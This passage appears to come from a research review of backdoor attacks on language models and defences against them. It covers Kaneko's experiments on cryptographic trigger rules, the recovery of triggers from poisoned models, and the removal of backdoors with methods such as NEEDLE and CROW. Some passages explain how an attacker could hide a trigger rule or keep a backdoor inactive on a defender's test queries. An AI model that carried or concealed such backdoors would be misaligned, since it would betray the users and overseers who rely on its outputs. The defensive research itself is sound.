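An attacker cannot get around the lemma by basing the verifier on a secret key if the model computes the verifier by itself. The key must come either from the input, including any system prompt, or from the weights. A defender with full access can read a key in the input. A key in the weights must have come from training, and in a poisoning attack it can only come through the labels, so the lemma applies as before. Kaneko excludes models that call an outside service to check a trigger, because a defender can deal with those by controlling network connections.

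A defender who reconstructs a verifier cannot always make triggers. If poisoning could install a signature check, the defender could learn to filter out triggered inputs, but only the attacker could produce them. The lemma therefore rules out a secret verifier, but not every cryptographic advantage the attacker could have.

It also does not cover backdoors that enter through the weights, the training randomness, or training inputs chosen to suit the secret. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt that never appeared in the training data. They searched for other texts that would push the weights in nearly the same direction as the secret pair would. They wanted to let data owners trace the use of their texts, and they do not claim that the secret is cryptographically hard to recover.

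### A secret position and a secret sum

Kaneko tested the lemma's two cases on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker trained the model to answer triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. Both verifiers used a secret list of weights, w, and treated x as a trigger when

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512.

In the easy verifier, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A learner can find that position by trying all 16.

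For the hard verifier, all 16 weights were random. Suppose there were only two weights, 3 and 700. The input (500, 2) gives 3 × 500 + 700 × 2 = 2,900, which leaves a remainder of 852 when divided by 1,024, so it is a trigger. The input (500, 4) leaves a remainder of 204, so it is not a trigger. Recovering the weights from random examples is an instance of learning with rounding, which *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer* (2024) describes as a noiseless version of learning with errors, a standard problem in lattice cryptography.

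A network can compute a cryptographic rule even when no efficient algorithm can learn that rule from random examples. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, if the learning-with-rounding problem is hard for moderately sized moduli, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every network with two hidden layers from examples with Gaussian inputs.

The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples. The defender's model answered yes or no instead of giving the hostile sentence. The table shows percentage accuracy on new inputs, averaged over three runs, with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Guessing would score 50%.

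| Model | Secret position: attacker | Secret position: defender | Secret sum: attacker | Secret sum: defender | Secret sum: attacker, on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 | 87 |

Both sides learned the secret position, but neither learned the secret sum. With the secret sum, Llama-3 gave the hostile sentence as often on new triggers as on other new inputs (30% of each).

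Learning with rounding provides little cryptographic hardness for lists of only 16 numbers, so Kaneko relies instead on the rule being hard for gradient descent to learn. In *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) explain that related rules are hard to learn because the gradient is almost the same whatever the secret is, so each training step reveals very little about it. They also cite a lower bound on the running time of learners that use only statistical averages of the data. For 16 numbers and a prime modulus near 1,024, the bound is on the order of 10^22 steps. It doesn't strictly apply to Kaneko's experiment, because 1,024 is not prime and the proof doesn't cover neural network training.

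The last column of the table shows how an attacker could benefit without installing a rule. The models partly memorised which training inputs were triggers, so the attacker could keep using many of those inputs. As with the tax office's secret list, knowing some entries on a random list does not help a defender predict the others. The lemma does not cover this attack because it measures success only on new inputs.

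The experiment also shows why the lemma requires training inputs to come from D. An attacker could instead train on lists whose only non-zero number is 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. For each position, the ten labels give the ten binary digits of the secret weight. For example, a weight of 700 gives remainders of 700, 376 and 752 for the first three lists, so its first three digits are 1, 0 and 1. These 160 chosen examples reveal the whole key, and a training procedure designed to decode them could install the rule. A defender could query the finished model on the same 160 lists, but the attacker could make the backdoor inactive on those lists.

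### How many examples each side needs

In a second experiment, Kaneko used text and made an input a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. The non-triggers included texts with up to k − 1 of these strings. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest with which the attacker and the defender each reached 95% accuracy. For every k, the attacker's median size was either equal to the defender's or one step smaller. Each step is a factor of about three, so this is only a rough match.

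In a harder version, the defender had no correct labels. A tool called PICCOLO searched the backdoored model for strings likely to activate the backdoor, and the defender labelled new texts by running the model on them. For one or two strings, this took no more examples than before, and for three to eight it took about one step more. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed. The search also used the attacker's exact response, which gave PICCOLO a considerable advantage. A bank that doesn't know what a backdoor makes the model do could not run the search this way.

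Kaneko then tested three published attacks, averaging the results over the four models. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success | False activations | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | Sentence structure | 84 | 12 | 86 | 84 |
| StyleBkd | Writing style | 76 | 18 | 79 | 80 |
| BITE | Statistical pattern of words | 89 | 9 | 90 | 88 |

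The designers of these attacks tried to evade particular detectors, but this did not make the rules any harder to learn for a defender who had labelled examples.

### Getting hold of triggers

A blind purifier has no labelled triggers, and Kaneko states that access to the weights does not supply them. Defenders usually get triggers by deliberately trying to break a model or by investigating a past attack, and may find only a few. With ten triggers for the secret-position rule, defenders scored between 48% and 54%, no better than guessing.

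Triggers can sometimes be recovered from poisoned language models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) prompted models with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and many responded with memorised poisoned examples. The researchers then searched this output for phrases that sharply changed the model's behaviour. They detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed malicious response and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but it was tested mainly on triggers that were fixed phrases.

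Triggers defined by meaning may leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues used 510, so a wider search might have found more.

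### From a known rule to a clean model

Reconstructing the verifier leaves the backdoor in place. The bank could use the reconstructed rule as a filter, but when triggers are rare, an error rate that looks small in a balanced test produces many false alarms. For example, if 100 inputs in a million are triggers and the filter is right on 88% of triggers and 88% of other inputs, it would miss 12 triggers and wrongly flag about 120,000 ordinary inputs.

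Training the model to forget a known trigger can also go wrong. One common method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to make the attacker's response less likely on triggered inputs. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) points out that this automatically raises the scores of all other responses, correct or not. A trigger that used to force an approval might then force a refusal. The bank would see the original attack success rate fall to zero even though the trigger still controlled the decision. The paper's alternative trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger, which again requires knowing the trigger.

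*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares methods for removing backdoors from two language models with 4 billion parameters each. The paper's own method, NEEDLE, finds the direction in which a known trigger shifts the model's activations, then edits the weights so that the layers no longer shift activations in that direction. The table shows the attack success rate remaining after each method, as a percentage averaged over six poisoning attacks.

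| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| CROW | No | 5.0 | 63.3 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6 | 27.8 |

Knowing the trigger did not guarantee removal. After fine-tuning on triggered prompts, backdoors that inserted a secret key into computer code still succeeded 84% to 91.5% of the time. One likely reason is that the fine-tuning used general instructions, while those backdoors responded to requests for code.

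The methods that a blind purifier could use were even less reliable, although none of these backdoors had cryptographic protection. CROW, which penalises abrupt changes between a network's layers, almost eliminated the backdoors in Gemma but lowered the model's performance on standard tests by about 15%. In Qwen, the attack kept most of its success rate.
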